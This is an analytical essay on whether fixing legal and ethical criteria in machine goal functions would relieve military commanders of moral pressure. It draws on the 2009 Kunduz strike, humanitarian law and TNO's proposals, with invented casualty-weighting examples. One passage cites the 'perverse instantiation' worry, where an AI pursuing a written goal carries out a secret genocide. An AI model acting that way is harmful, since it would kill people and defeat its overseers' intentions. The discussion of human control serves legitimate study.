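# Moral pressure on military commanders and the case for fixing ethical and legal criteria in machine objectives

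## What a commander must judge before using force

A military commander who orders an attack has to judge whether the law allows the target and whether the expected gain justifies the harm to any civilians nearby. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, sets the rules for that judgement. Some defence researchers want to write legal and ethical criteria into a machine's objective before a mission begins, as a goal function (a formula that gives each possible outcome a value), so that commanders need not weigh them under fire. Much of their argument concerns moral pressure, the strain of having to make, and answer for, a decision that may wrongly kill people. Critics reply that such a machine would replace the commander's judgement. Prosecutors and judges later examined the night of a 2009 air strike in Afghanistan almost minute by minute, so the case shows in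 unusual detail what that judgement involves.

### The sandbank at Kunduz

On 3 September 2009 insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers in northern Afghanistan and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a base commanded by Colonel K., a German officer in ISAF, the NATO-led force in the country. Rešlová's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany* reproduces the European Court of Human Rights' account of the next few hours. A surveillance aircraft found the tankers at about a quarter past midnight, and its video showed several vehicles and many people. An informant told the base that no civilians were there. At 12.48 the aircraft ran low on fuel and left. Around 1 a.m. Colonel K. declared "troops in contact", although his soldiers had not literally met an enemy, and two American F-15 jets came to the river.

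The jets arrived at about 1.10. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to disperse the people, a manoeuvre called a show of force, but Colonel K. refused. They recommended heavier bombs, but he chose the smallest available, with delayed fuses to limit the blast. At 1.49 the pilots dropped two 500-pound bombs.

The insurgents had in fact enlisted people from nearby villages to siphon off the fuel. Two sons of Abdul Hanan, who later took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, were among the dead, aged 12 and 8. Nobody has established the full toll. An Afghan presidential commission counted 99 dead, 30 of them civilians, and the UN mission compiled a list of 109. The German federal prosecutor thought it probable that about fifty people had been killed or injured.

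Colonel K. had about forty minutes with the jets overhead, and a fair amount of evidence. It was the middle of the night, the nearest village was at least 850 metres away, the insurgents were strong in the area, and intelligence had warned of an attack on his base with vehicles full of explosives. He had the informant called at least seven times. But he had only one informant, the pilots could not tell Taliban from villagers by their clothes, and the tankers were still stuck.

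### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes under the title *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States signed but never ratified it. However, states generally accept core parts of the treaty as customary law, which binds them whether or not they have joined. The fighting in Afghanistan was not a war between states, but the German Federal Court of Justice held in its 2016 judgment on the same strike that the principles of Articles 51 and 57 apply in internal conflicts too. Wedel presents this judgment in *Afghanistan, Bombing of a Civilian Truck*.

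A commander must first apply the principle of distinction, which under Article 48 allows the parties to a conflict to direct their operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. At Kunduz the stolen tankers and the armed fighters were lawful targets, but the villagers were not. The German prosecutor accepted that even those helping to free the tankers should count as civilians.

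If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the commander to consider that person a civilian. Article 52 sets a similar rule for houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the rule. The German prosecutor, in the reasoning that Rešlová reproduces, held that the circumstances gave sufficient indications of a legitimate target and that the law required "no absolute certainty". An officer looking at people on an infrared screen therefore has to decide both who they probably are and how sure he needs to be.

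Article 57 adds duties of precaution. Those who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it;
- give effective advance warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit;
- where several targets offer a similar advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least;
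- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Queguiner calls these clear standards of conduct, despite flexible wording that allows for inevitable mistakes and misjudgements. The flexibility comes mostly from the word "feasible". The Federal Court of Justice found that Colonel K. had done what was feasible, since the jets had watched the sandbank for at least twenty minutes, the informant had confirmed his story seven times, and the pilots had given their own assessment. The low pass he refused would have served as a kind of warning. The prosecutor answered that a warning could have defeated the aim of killing the fighters, and that the colonel did not have to accept the risk of the Taliban recovering the fuel. This is a possible reading of the article, though it may seem generous to the colonel, and it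 shows how much depends on the attacker's stated aim.

The duty to cancel an attack can run into physical limits. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, and a passenger train appeared while the bomb was in flight. A committee reviewing NATO's bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, examined the incident. NATO's commander said the crew had less than a second to react. Ekkehard Wenz, a German critic, argued from the cockpit video that they had considerably longer, but the committee thought that even his estimate gave them probably less than seven or eight seconds. The crew then dropped a second bomb on the other end of the bridge, and it also hit parts of the train. At least ten people died. The committee saw no basis for investigating the first bomb. It split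 over whether dropping the second was reckless, but agreed not to recommend investigating that one either.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful and some civilian harm still looks likely. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This means comparing forecasts of two different kinds of thing, which the ICTY committee acknowledged is difficult. Some cases are easy: nobody may bomb a refugee camp because people in it knit socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing a nearby field does not protect an ammunition dump. For cases in between, the committee listed questions it could not settle in general terms: what relative values to give to military advantage and civilian injury, what to count on each side, over what time and area, and how much danger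 a commander must accept for his own troops to spare civilians. Lawyers and engineers still disagree about whether anyone can quantify the comparison.

The Kunduz prosecutor weighed civilian deaths against military advantage, although he did not need to, since Colonel K. had credibly expected no civilian deaths. He wrote that even if the colonel should have foreseen several dozen civilian deaths, the strike would not have been out of all proportion to its expected advantage, and that only obvious excess would count against him. Many readers would take the word "excessive" to set a much stricter limit, but the prosecutor was deciding whether to bring criminal charges, not whether the colonel had chosen well.

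### The reasonable military commander

The ICTY committee said that the values of the "reasonable military commander" must determine whether civilian injury is excessive. This commander is an imagined officer, competent and acting in good faith, against whom others measure the real one. The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury, and it expected commanders with different training and national histories to disagree in close cases. But it thought that in many cases reasonable commanders would agree that an attack was clearly disproportionate.

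A commander's decision to use force is judged on what he knew or could have known at the time. In the judgment that Wedel presents, the Federal Court of Justice held that nobody can blame a commander for circumstances he could not have known about until afterwards. So the deaths of children at Kunduz did not by themselves make the order unlawful. By the same logic, a reckless order is still unlawful if it happens to harm no one.

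Two reasonable commanders can also look at the same facts and lawfully decide differently. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) retell a case from an American colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and there may or may not be families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in after the fighters at greater risk to themselves, or withdraw and give up the place. Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that distinction and proportionality offer little guidance here. The rules can exclude some options, but the commander must still choose how much risk to put on whom.

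### Orders, advisers and the targeting cycle

A commander must follow rules of engagement as well as the treaty. These are orders from political and military authorities on when and how force may be used, and they are often more restrictive than the law. According to the German prosecutor, ISAF's rules gave civilians more protection than international law required, for the sake of a long-term political settlement, so he treated any breach of them as irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful. An officer can therefore disobey his orders without breaking the law. Rules of engagement also show that soldiers are already used to working with criteria that someone else has fixed in advance.

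Article 82 of the Protocol obliges states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. The advisers give advice on how the rules apply to a planned attack, but the commander makes the decision.

For planned attacks, the US armed forces spread the work over a joint targeting cycle, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's (2018) doctrine on joint targeting. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff names its six phases, roughly explained here in parentheses: end state and commander's objectives (working out what the campaign is for); target development and prioritization (finding and checking targets); capabilities analysis (comparing weapons and their likely side effects); commander's decision and force assignment (obtaining the commander's approval); mission planning and force execution (carrying out the strike, with a last check); and assessment (studying the result).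 When a target turns up unexpectedly, as the tankers did, staff and commanders have an hour or less to do much of this.

### Where a machine can enter

Software can take part in such a decision in different ways. It can supply facts. At Kunduz, for example, a program might have counted the people on the video and flagged that some were carrying containers rather than weapons. It can also recommend an option, such as a low pass before any bomb is dropped. Software that analyses information and recommends options, but leaves the decision to a human, is called a decision support system. Alternatively, a machine can apply criteria that people set beforehand and release or withhold the weapon without further human input.

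The boundaries are not sharp. Van Diggelen and colleagues, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, point out that a system which only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile may well lead people further down the chain to use force. They also ask when a machine stops carrying out a human decision and starts making one. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that someone made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the acoustic signature of a type of ship is harder to classify, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it identifies as a threat is harder still. Van Diggelen and colleagues place such machines on a spectrum and leave it to experts to judge whether a given machine has some freedom to interpret its orders.

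Military writers describe the human's position relative to the "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human before the loop, a person sets the machine's values and limits beforehand and does not approve each action.

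Whether that last arrangement is acceptable depends partly on the definition of meaningful human control, the contested requirement that humans keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for a system's use of force. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control, but the letter did not settle what it is. Van Diggelen and colleagues propose that it means humans make all the moral decisions, with enough time and information to make them properly. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that people have made in advance, which they call prior control, as opposed to realtime control at the moment the problem arises. Prior control leaves more time to deliberate, but the further ahead people decide, the less accurate their information about the situation. Realtime control, which Colonel K. exercised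 in an ordinary form during his forty minutes, allows more accurate information but less time. Van Diggelen and colleagues would typically use both, making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping the means to adjust them at the last minute.

Would fixing the criteria beforehand have helped an officer in his position to judge? Or would it have taken the judgement away from him?

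## The proposal: a goal function set before the mission

In 2019, five researchers at TNO, including Elands and Huizing, argued in the Dutch military journal *Militaire Spectator* that criteria set beforehand would help commanders to decide. Under their proposal, the legislator would put a society's ethical and legal values into a mathematical function, the commander would add the goals of the mission, and a machine would then look for the course of action with the best score. They presented this as a way to keep meaningful human control over intelligent systems. They avoid the word "autonomous" because many people take it to mean that a machine sets its own ethical goals, which they think no machine should ever do.

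Elands and colleagues argue in part that people already struggle to control military operations. Officers often have to interpret their rules of engagement, sometimes in a hurry. Elands and colleagues find it unsurprising that some officers feel uncertain or uncomfortable about making ethical decisions, and believe the legislator should make them instead. They also complain that commanders seldom quantify the link between an action and the mission. Staffs then tend to measure effort, such as sorties flown or munitions dropped, when they should measure effects.

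Modern operations also involve so many people and programs that hardly anyone can follow the whole process. Software already helps to estimate collateral damage, and its designers decided which information matters. A commander who relies on such an estimate relies on their choices, which he may not know about. This seems right, and it weakens the objection that a goal function would bring outside values into a decision that had been the commander's alone. However, a goal function would also add several more people who shape the decision. The researchers answer that each person's contribution would at least be explicit and open to inspection.

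### Why weights and not only rules

The most obvious way to make a machine respect law and ethics is to program the rules of engagement into it. Elands and colleagues grant that this has advantages, since people can read the rules and can generally tell when a machine has broken one. But somebody would have to write a rule for every situation the machine might meet, and when two rules conflict, the machine needs a way to trade them off.

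A year earlier, Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) had raised the problem of coverage for autonomous machines in general in *Telling autonomous systems what to do*. They held that nobody can provide procedures for all possible failures and situations, because the number of combinations of states and actions would explode. For example, if twenty yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are just over a million possible situations, and with ten available actions there are more than ten million pairs to cover. One rule can cover many situations, so this count exaggerates the work, but gaps in the rules are no easier to find.

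Werkhoven and colleagues proposed instead that people tell the machine what to achieve and let it work out how. People would supply goal functions, which assign a utility (a numerical value) to every possible outcome of the machine's actions and can include rules, norms, constraints and moral values. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, credit the term "ethical goal function" to the Werkhoven paper and one of their own. They use it for explicit functions that society, or its representatives, would craft with the help of science and technology.

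In 2019 Elands and colleagues explained the idea using the example of an automated car that takes a passenger from A to B. The passenger cares about comfort and arrival time, and society cares about the environment and road safety. Each goal gets a weight, and the car chooses the route and driving style that best meet the weighted goals overall. Heavy traffic can change the best route without anyone changing a weight. Commanders now usually begin with a desired end state and work towards it. Under a goal function no end state is fixed in advance, and a very important goal gets a large weight.

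Enough gain on the other goals can still outweigh a heavily weighted one. A prohibition holds whatever the gain, so the researchers offer the option of hard-coding some rules, such as the rules of engagement, as "red lines" that no score can override. They accept that the machine may then have to pass over the option with the best score, but in return they expect people to trust the machine more and to understand its behaviour faster.

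The proposal also includes a standard for judging the result. The machine must make the decisions that qualified people would make in the same situation if they had enough time and the relevant information. Unlike the reasonable military commander of the law of war, these imagined people have the time and information that the real commander lacked. A machine can perhaps make up for the lack of time, because people deliberated earlier and it calculates quickly. It cannot so easily make up for missing information, and a machine at Kunduz would still have lacked information about who was standing on the sandbank.

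### Who sets what

Elands and colleagues divide the work along the lines of the separation of powers:

- The legislator writes the ethical goal function, which includes the laws of war and should preferably apply to any type of military operation.
- The government and the military authorities set the strategic goals of a particular mission and its rules of engagement.
- The commander turns these into a mission goal function, which has to comply with the legislator's ethical goals, the law and the rules of engagement.
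- The manufacturer tests the machine against the ethical goal function, and against various mission goal functions and scenarios, before anyone deploys it.
- The courts decide who has to answer for unlawful acts, using evidence and explanations from the commander, the manufacturer and the machine.

This division only works if the machine's goals (the "what") are separate from its ability to solve problems (the "how"). In conventional software, the manufacturer's programmers often embed the objectives in the code that solves the problem, where others can hardly find or change them. With a separate function, the legislator can update the values without redesigning the machine, and NGOs, allies and courts can read them. The researchers suggest that blockchain might keep malicious people from tampering with the function, and they insist that the machine itself must not be able to change it.

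The legislator has to keep revising the goal function because society and technology change. Elands and colleagues want regular updates through what they call a socio-technological feedback loop, in which experience with the machine leads to changes in its values. In *Requisite Variety*, Aliman and Kester compare these updates to elections, in which a democracy asks its citizens what they want at regular intervals rather than continuously.

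In an emergency, if a mission has to start and no ethical goal function is available, the commander may write the ethical and legal part himself, and the legislator can evaluate his choices. This may be a sensible stopgap, but it returns these decisions to the commander when he has the least time to make them. The proposal therefore relieves him only if the legislator has done its work before the crisis.

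### How the machine scores the options

The machine first uses its observations to estimate the current state of the world, including its own condition. It then predicts how each available course of action might change that state, and scores the changes with the goal function. Since a shot may miss, one course of action can have several possible results with different scores, and the machine has to combine those scores into one number before it can compare courses of action.

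To put this in symbols, let s be the present state, a an action, and s′ a state that may follow. The simplest goal function is a weighted sum:

U(s, a, s′) = w₁g₁(s, a, s′) + w₂g₂(s, a, s′) + …

Each g measures how well the change serves one goal, and each w is the weight of that goal. One way to combine the possible results is to take the expected utility, the average of U weighted by the probability of each result:

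EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s, a, s′), summed over all possible s′.

The machine then picks the action with the highest EU. Alternatively, it can compare only the worst result each action could have and pick the action whose worst result is least bad. Elands and colleagues mention both methods as examples but do not commit to either, or to a particular formula for U, and they do not say who should make the choice.

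The function includes the starting state s and the action a, as well as the final state s′, so that it can account for how an outcome is reached. Werkhoven and colleagues had spoken of the utility of outcomes, which would be U(s′). By 2019 the TNO researchers were assigning values to transitions, meaning the whole step from one state through an action to another. They took this from *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019), a paper on artificial general intelligence, which is AI with broad, roughly human abilities. Aliman and Kester worry about "perverse instantiation", where a machine achieves the goal as written in a way that nobody intended. For example, a machine asked to make everyone flourish could carry out a secret genocide until only a few uninformed people are left, all of them flourishing. A function that scored only final states would rate this outcome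 highly because it would leave out the killing.

The final state may be the same whether a civilian dies from a commander's own fire or from an enemy weapon, but most people, and the law, treat the two deaths differently. Aliman and Kester's *Requisite Variety* cites psychological work according to which people judge an act by who did it, what was done and who suffered, as well as by the result. The paper also proposes giving the function U a subscript x for the person who judges, since two people can judge the same event differently. That makes the function a better model of human morality, but it also raises the problem of combining the judgements of millions of people.

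Before the machine chooses a course of action, the commander can build trust in it by asking what his goal function would lead to in hypothetical scenarios. Once it has chosen, the machine explains its choice, and the commander can approve or veto it. During the mission, the machine reports estimates of how well things are going, and the commander or an operator can abort if it performs badly or if a fault makes it depart from the function. However, anyone who intervenes against a plan that the machine derived from the function will be accountable for disregarding the limits that the legislator and the military authorities set, and may have to justify himself in court. This could discourage commanders from using the veto.

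### The promised relief

Elands and colleagues note that a commander may find it hard, in the heat of the moment, to balance a plan's effectiveness against law and ethics, even with a legal adviser beside him. Setting the goal function in advance, at the right level of responsibility, is supposed to prevent a situation in which "an inordinate amount of moral pressure is placed on military commanders" and their operators, "possibly leading to over-cautious decisions and less effective actions". They add that the approach avoids the increased risk of human error from cognitive bias, which they attribute to time pressure and the fog of war (the confusion and missing information of battle).

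The paper cites no evidence for the claim about moral pressure. For the claim about bias, it cites *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's general book on judgement, and an article by Merel Ekelhof on military targeting. It reports no experiment of its own with commanders. The word "possibly" also matters, because the claim is much stronger without it.

The researchers expect four improvements from their framework: the public can inspect the values; people set the goals while the machine only calculates; users can measure how actions contribute to the mission; and responsibility for ethical values lies at the proper level. They write that these claims "remain to be validated through scientific research". They do not list relief from moral pressure separately, though it would presumably follow from putting responsibility at another level. They planned choice experiments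 to help develop the goal functions, tests of how humans and machines together perform against an ethical goal function, and work on building robust systems. They did not announce a study of whether commanders are over-cautious.

### Refugees, drones and a lost picture

A later TNO paper, *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), contains a scenario that shows what such a function might do. The paper was written for the first global summit on responsible military AI, which the Dutch government hosted. In the scenario, UN soldiers hold a compound in a country in civil war. As villagers flee towards it from insurgents, radar detects dozens of small drones, armed with grenades, heading the same way. The commander turns on her counter-drone system and sends up a camera drone so that she can avoid hitting attacking drones above the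 refugees, where a falling grenade could kill someone.

Then she loses her video feed. She can keep firing and risk hitting refugees she can no longer see. She can cease fire and let the drones attack the compound. It has armoured shelters, but the first refugees will soon arrive there and have nowhere to hide. Or she can switch the counter-drone system to fully automatic. The system still receives information from her drone, and its designers built it not to fire at drones above people, but it is less accurate than a skilled human operator.

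The paper gives no numbers, so this example uses invented ones. The machine predicts average casualties among refugees and among the compound's own people, plus damage on a simple scale. The legislator has set harm weights of 10 for each refugee casualty, 6 for each casualty among the compound's own people, and 1 for each unit of damage. The machine minimizes total harm, which is the same as maximizing utility, because utility here is harm with the sign reversed.

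| Option (invented figures) | Refugee casualties | Own casualties | Damage | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep firing manually | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 10.2 |
| Cease fire | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4 | 13 |
| Switch to automatic | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 |

For manual fire the sum is 10 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 = 10.2. Automatic fire has the lowest total, so the machine recommends it.

The result depends on the weights, but not on their exact values. If the other weights stay the same, including 6 for a soldier, the machine would recommend automatic fire when a refugee casualty weighs between 7 and 50, manual fire below 7, and ceasing fire above 50. Two legislators could therefore disagree fairly sharply about the value of civilian lives relative to soldiers' lives and still get the same recommendation here. This favours the proposal, because a function can be useful before anyone has agreed on precise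 numbers. But a goal function has to fix how much danger a commander must accept for his own troops to spare civilians, which the ICTY committee left open. This function fixes it by weighting refugee and soldier casualties at a ratio of 10 to 6.

Now suppose that the machine compares worst cases. The worst plausible result of manual fire is 6 refugee casualties, 1 casualty among the compound's own people and 2 units of damage. The corresponding figures are 2, 4 and 6 for ceasing fire, and 5, 2 and 3 for automatic fire. With the original weights, the totals are 68 for manual fire, 50 for ceasing fire and 65 for automatic fire. The machine now recommends ceasing fire, although nobody has changed the value of a life. Under this rule, it recommends manual fire if the refugee weight is below 5.5 and ceasing fire if it is above 5.5, so no refugee weight leads it to recommend automatic fire.

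The averaging rule accepts a small chance of many dead refugees in exchange for a better result over many such incidents. The worst-case rule guards against that disaster but raises the expected casualties among the compound's own people. The choice between them decides who bears the danger just as much as the weights do, though an engineer might easily regard it as a technical detail. If the legislator is to set the ethical criteria, it will have to make this choice as well.

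A red line can exclude the option with the lowest total. On the same figures, with a refugee weight of 5, manual fire scores 6.2 and automatic fire 7. If the rules of engagement forbid manual fire without a live picture of the refugees, and none is available, the machine accepts the slightly higher total. Transitions also matter. If a refugee hurt by the compound's own fire counts as 20 instead of 10, and that fire causes all the refugee casualties under automatic fire, the total for automatic fire rises from 9 to 13. It then ties with ceasing fire, where the enemy's drones do the harm.

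In the scenario the commander switches to automatic. She also orders her people to help the refugees find shelter, which was not one of her three options. This works until refugees report that the insurgents are gathering heavy vehicles in the village, including rocket artillery. Elands and colleagues leave open whether she should stop countering the attack and send her drone to watch the village. They say that designers must, if possible, extend the function and the machine's model of the world to include new risks, and that a human operator must take over in situations the function and model do not cover. The operator would then have to make a new and urgent decision, probably when it is hardest to make.

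In this story, the machine is useful only because it still has the information that the commander has lost. It does not judge refugees' lives more wisely than she does, and it shoots less accurately than a good operator. The commander also still decides, in the middle of the attack, to hand control to it.

### What the later versions changed

Leon Kester, a co-author in both 2018 and 2019, later qualified the proposal in work with Nadisha-Marie Aliman. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) hold that where the moral stakes are high, a utility function "cannot be a conventional one", meaning one that values only the consequences of actions, as the weighted sums in the refugee example do. Their main reason is a set of proofs in population ethics that no ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain plausible ethical demands all at once. It is not obvious how much these proofs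 matter for a single air defence engagement. The alternatives Aliman and Kester propose include functions that also account for the agent, the action and the person judging, and weighted mixtures of several moral theories.

Aliman and Kester also warn that a moral model assumes the people who write it know the options, the relevant facts or the possible outcomes beforehand. But people often decide well by inventing an option that nobody had listed, as the commander in the scenario did when she sent help to the refugees. Aliman and Kester quote the physicist David Deutsch, who considers it a mistake to think of decision-making as choosing from existing options by a fixed formula. They therefore regard any machine-readable model of morality as a temporary approximation that people must keep updating.

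If designers are unsure which values are right, they can build that uncertainty into the goal function. Aliman and Kester would then have the machine ask a person when the uncertainty matters, and they recommend leaving any moral gamble to people. This advice is hard to follow in the situations where TNO most wants goals specified in advance, because people may not have time to answer.

In 2019 Elands, Huizing and colleagues said that talk of humans in, on or out of "the loop" confuses the debate because it suggests a single person and a single loop. In 2023 Elands and colleagues adopted a similar term, the human before the loop. They reserve it for situations where a human in the loop is unrealistic or impossible, such as a saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive at once than people can deal with one by one. In many other situations, they say, a human in the loop may be best, and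 a moral model can then serve as decision support. The commander's approval was a standard step in 2019, but by 2023 it depended on the case.

The 2023 procedure is also narrower than the legislator's function, which was for any type of operation. A team of lawyers, legislators, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and NGOs examines one specific system in one specific context. The team assesses the risks of unintentional harm, defines goals and values, and decides whether the system needs a "harm model". A set of rules may be enough for a fairly predictable system in a limited setting, such as the Goalkeeper, a gun that defends Dutch warships at close range. If the team chooses a harm model, it must check, for instance in simulations, that the system keeps unintentional harm below an acceptable level across many situations before approving a first deployment.

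Elands and colleagues describe any such model as an approximation whose usefulness depends on the situation. They call for substantial research before anyone applies the method to complex systems in complex situations. They also admit that no established body judges whether a team represents everyone it should. This is a serious gap, because the proposal's authority comes from the claim that the right people set the values.

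By 2024 the goal function had become one tool among many. *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, describes four linked loops of governance, design, development and operation, through which people keep revising a system throughout its life. It lists the ethical goal function as one of fifteen methods and functions, alongside training soldiers, choosing training data and fencing off the area where the machine works. Its definition of a goal function covers software that draws conclusions from rules about what is obligatory or permitted, as well as weighted sums, so it no longer treats rules and weights as competing approaches.

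In Heijnen and colleagues' own scenario, several people share the moral decisions. Suicide drivers keep attacking a base with cars full of explosives, and the guards have very little time to react. The military organisation decides to use remotely activated guns, the base commander authorises their installation, and a guard gives the order that lets them fire within a set zone, where base staff may also be present. No single goal function settles all these decisions. Heijnen and colleagues say that no choice of methods can guarantee that humans and machines together will behave responsibly in every situation. They also warn that people find it hard to put their values into words, because much moral judgement is implicit and emotional. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) have since developed ethical goal functions for automated vehicles with a Dutch sample, and tied them to the same feedback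 loop.

Neither the 2023 paper nor the 2024 chapter repeats the claim that moral pressure makes commanders over-cautious. The 2023 paper describes a different and more modest advantage, which is that people make goals and values explicit before the mission rather than leaving full responsibility for this to the team that carries it out. That could be a good reason to specify goals and values in advance even if commanders are not too cautious.

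### The argument in five premises

The researchers never set out their argument step by step. In its ambitious 2019 form, it needs at least the following premises:

1. Moral pressure makes commanders over-cautious. They hold back from actions that law and ethics, correctly applied to the available information, would favour.
2. Time pressure and poor information bias commanders, so that they make errors which they would avoid with more time and better information.
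3. The people entitled to set the ethical and legal criteria can do so beforehand, in a form that a machine can use and that still fits the situation when it arises.
4. A machine would apply these criteria more reliably than a commander under fire.
5. Human judgement then takes place earlier, when the legislator and the commander set the function, and the machine does not displace it.

The argument depends on some of these premises more than others. Even if commanders are not over-cautious, specifying criteria in advance might still be worthwhile as a remedy for haste and bias. But if nobody can write adequate criteria beforehand, evidence of commanders' weaknesses does not help the proposal, because the machine would have no suitable criteria to apply. Someone who rejects the fifth premise could find the machine unacceptable even if it made fewer mistakes than commanders.

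## Does moral pressure make commanders over-cautious?

A commander can hold fire for many reasons besides conscience. Colonel K., who ordered the Kunduz strike, might have dreaded killing villagers. He might also have worried about a criminal inquiry in Germany or his next promotion, and he had to decide in the middle of the night with two jets waiting overhead. Any of these pressures could have led him to send the jets home instead. The first premise of the TNO argument holds only if moral pressure in particular makes commanders over-cautious, because the proposal is meant to relieve them by moving the ethical choice to someone else.

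In practice the causes overlap, since an officer who has to answer for a death may fear both his conscience and the court. But they would respond to different changes. An officer who feared only prosecution would relax if he had immunity, and one who feared only for his career would relax if his superiors promised to back him. An officer under moral pressure would still hesitate even if he knew nobody would ever find out. General stress from noise, exhaustion or personal danger could make him either rash or timid. If the problem is fear of the courts, a legislature could change the liability rules without anyone building a machine.

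### When is holding fire a mistake?

To show that commanders are over-cautious, one has to know both how often they hold fire and how often law and ethics would have favoured an attack.

Suppose a commander is watching a man who is probably, but not certainly, a fighter. Let p be the probability that the man is hostile, A the cost of attacking him if he is not, and H the cost of holding fire if he is. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and holding fire has an expected cost of pH. Attacking is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which works out as:

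p > A / (A + H)

In an invented example, the loss from wrongly killing a civilian is A = 9 and the loss from wrongly letting a fighter go is H = 1. The commander should then attack only if p, the probability that the man is a fighter, is above 0.90. At p = 0.92, attacking has an expected loss of 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 and holding fire has an expected loss of 0.92 × 1 = 0.92, so he should attack. But if he also fears blame for killing a civilian, and this fear adds 10 to A, his threshold rises to 19/20, or 0.95, and he holds fire.

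On these figures he is over-cautious. Over a hundred such encounters, his caution would spare eight civilians and let 92 fighters go. Some people will approve of that result, and they are in effect saying that A should be higher than 9. So a critic who calls a commander over-cautious is making a claim about the value of lives as well as about the commander's psychology.

Fear of blame can also lower a commander's threshold for attacking. If he spares a fighter who then kills soldiers, their families and his superiors may blame him for the deaths.

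| What the commander counts (invented figures) | A | H | He attacks if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm alone | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Harm, plus blame for killing a civilian | 19 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Harm, plus equal blame for either mistake | 19 | 11 | 0.63 |
| Harm, with civilians counted at less than half their proper value | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |

If the commander fears equal blame for either mistake, he will attack a man even if there is more than a one in three chance that the man is a civilian. The last row describes a commander who cares too little about distant people he sees on a screen. Moral pressure improves his judgement if it leads him to give their lives proper weight, which raises his threshold from 0.80 to 0.90.

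The law of war does not specify the right threshold, since Article 50's rule on doubtful cases gives no percentage. If the rule set the threshold at 0.95, the commander would be legally required to spare the man at 0.92. The Kunduz prosecutor's view that the law does not require absolute certainty rules out little beyond a threshold of 1.00. The rules on targeting mostly restrict what a commander may attack and seldom oblige him to attack anything, so an officer who spares a lawful target will normally have broken none of them. If he has made a mistake, it is usually an ethical or military one, because the fighter he let go may kill somebody.

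The model also leaves out the option of waiting. If a short delay would reveal for certain who the man is, then on the original figures waiting is worthwhile as long as the loss from the delay is below 0.72. At Kunduz the tankers were still stuck on the sandbank, so waiting may have done fairly little harm, though Colonel K. feared the Taliban would recover the fuel. Observers can find it hard to tell whether a commander is sensibly waiting for information or cannot bring himself to decide.

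### What soldiers say about their worst choices

Psychologists call that inability decision inertia. In *Cognition in crisis*, a thesis on emergency command teams, Power defines it as "the redundant deliberation of choice for no positive gain". The idea came from the observation that people most often criticised the handling of emergencies because actions failed, not because somebody had decided badly. *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences* links this inertia among emergency responders to the bad outcomes they foresee.

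*Virtue, choice, and storytelling* (May, Palace and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inertia from two similar ideas, omission bias and decision avoidance. A person with omission bias prefers to do nothing because he wants to avoid responsibility, and a person who avoids a decision puts it off or ignores it. Someone experiencing inertia knows that he needs to act but keeps struggling with the options, perhaps because he already expects to regret whatever he does.

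Inertia does not always lead to restraint, though it sounds like the condition the TNO researchers had in mind. A commander might order an attack and then see what may be a child near the target. If he is still weighing his options when the weapon lands, his indecision has killed someone whom a quick decision would have saved. So evidence of inertia among soldiers does not by itself show that they attack too seldom.

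Some of the closest evidence about soldiers comes from interviews. In *Conflict*, his doctoral thesis at the University of Liverpool, Shortland (2017) drew on accounts by soldiers who had fought in places such as Afghanistan and Iraq to study "least-worst" decisions, where every option looks bad and the soldier has to pick the least harmful. In *Colliding sacred values*, Shortland and Alison (2019) used similar interviews to build a theory of how soldiers choose. They used grounded theory, in which researchers derive their categories from the accounts instead of starting from a hypothesis.

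Shortland, Alison and colleagues (2020), in *Choice and Consequence*, interviewed members of the US armed forces with the critical decision method, which takes a person back through a real incident step by step. They found that many such incidents have no precedent to learn from. The influences they identified include the size and duration of the incident, and outside factors such as resources and political agendas. Moral pressure is at most one influence among several. A goal function would not give an officer more troops, and it would presumably not remove political agendas.

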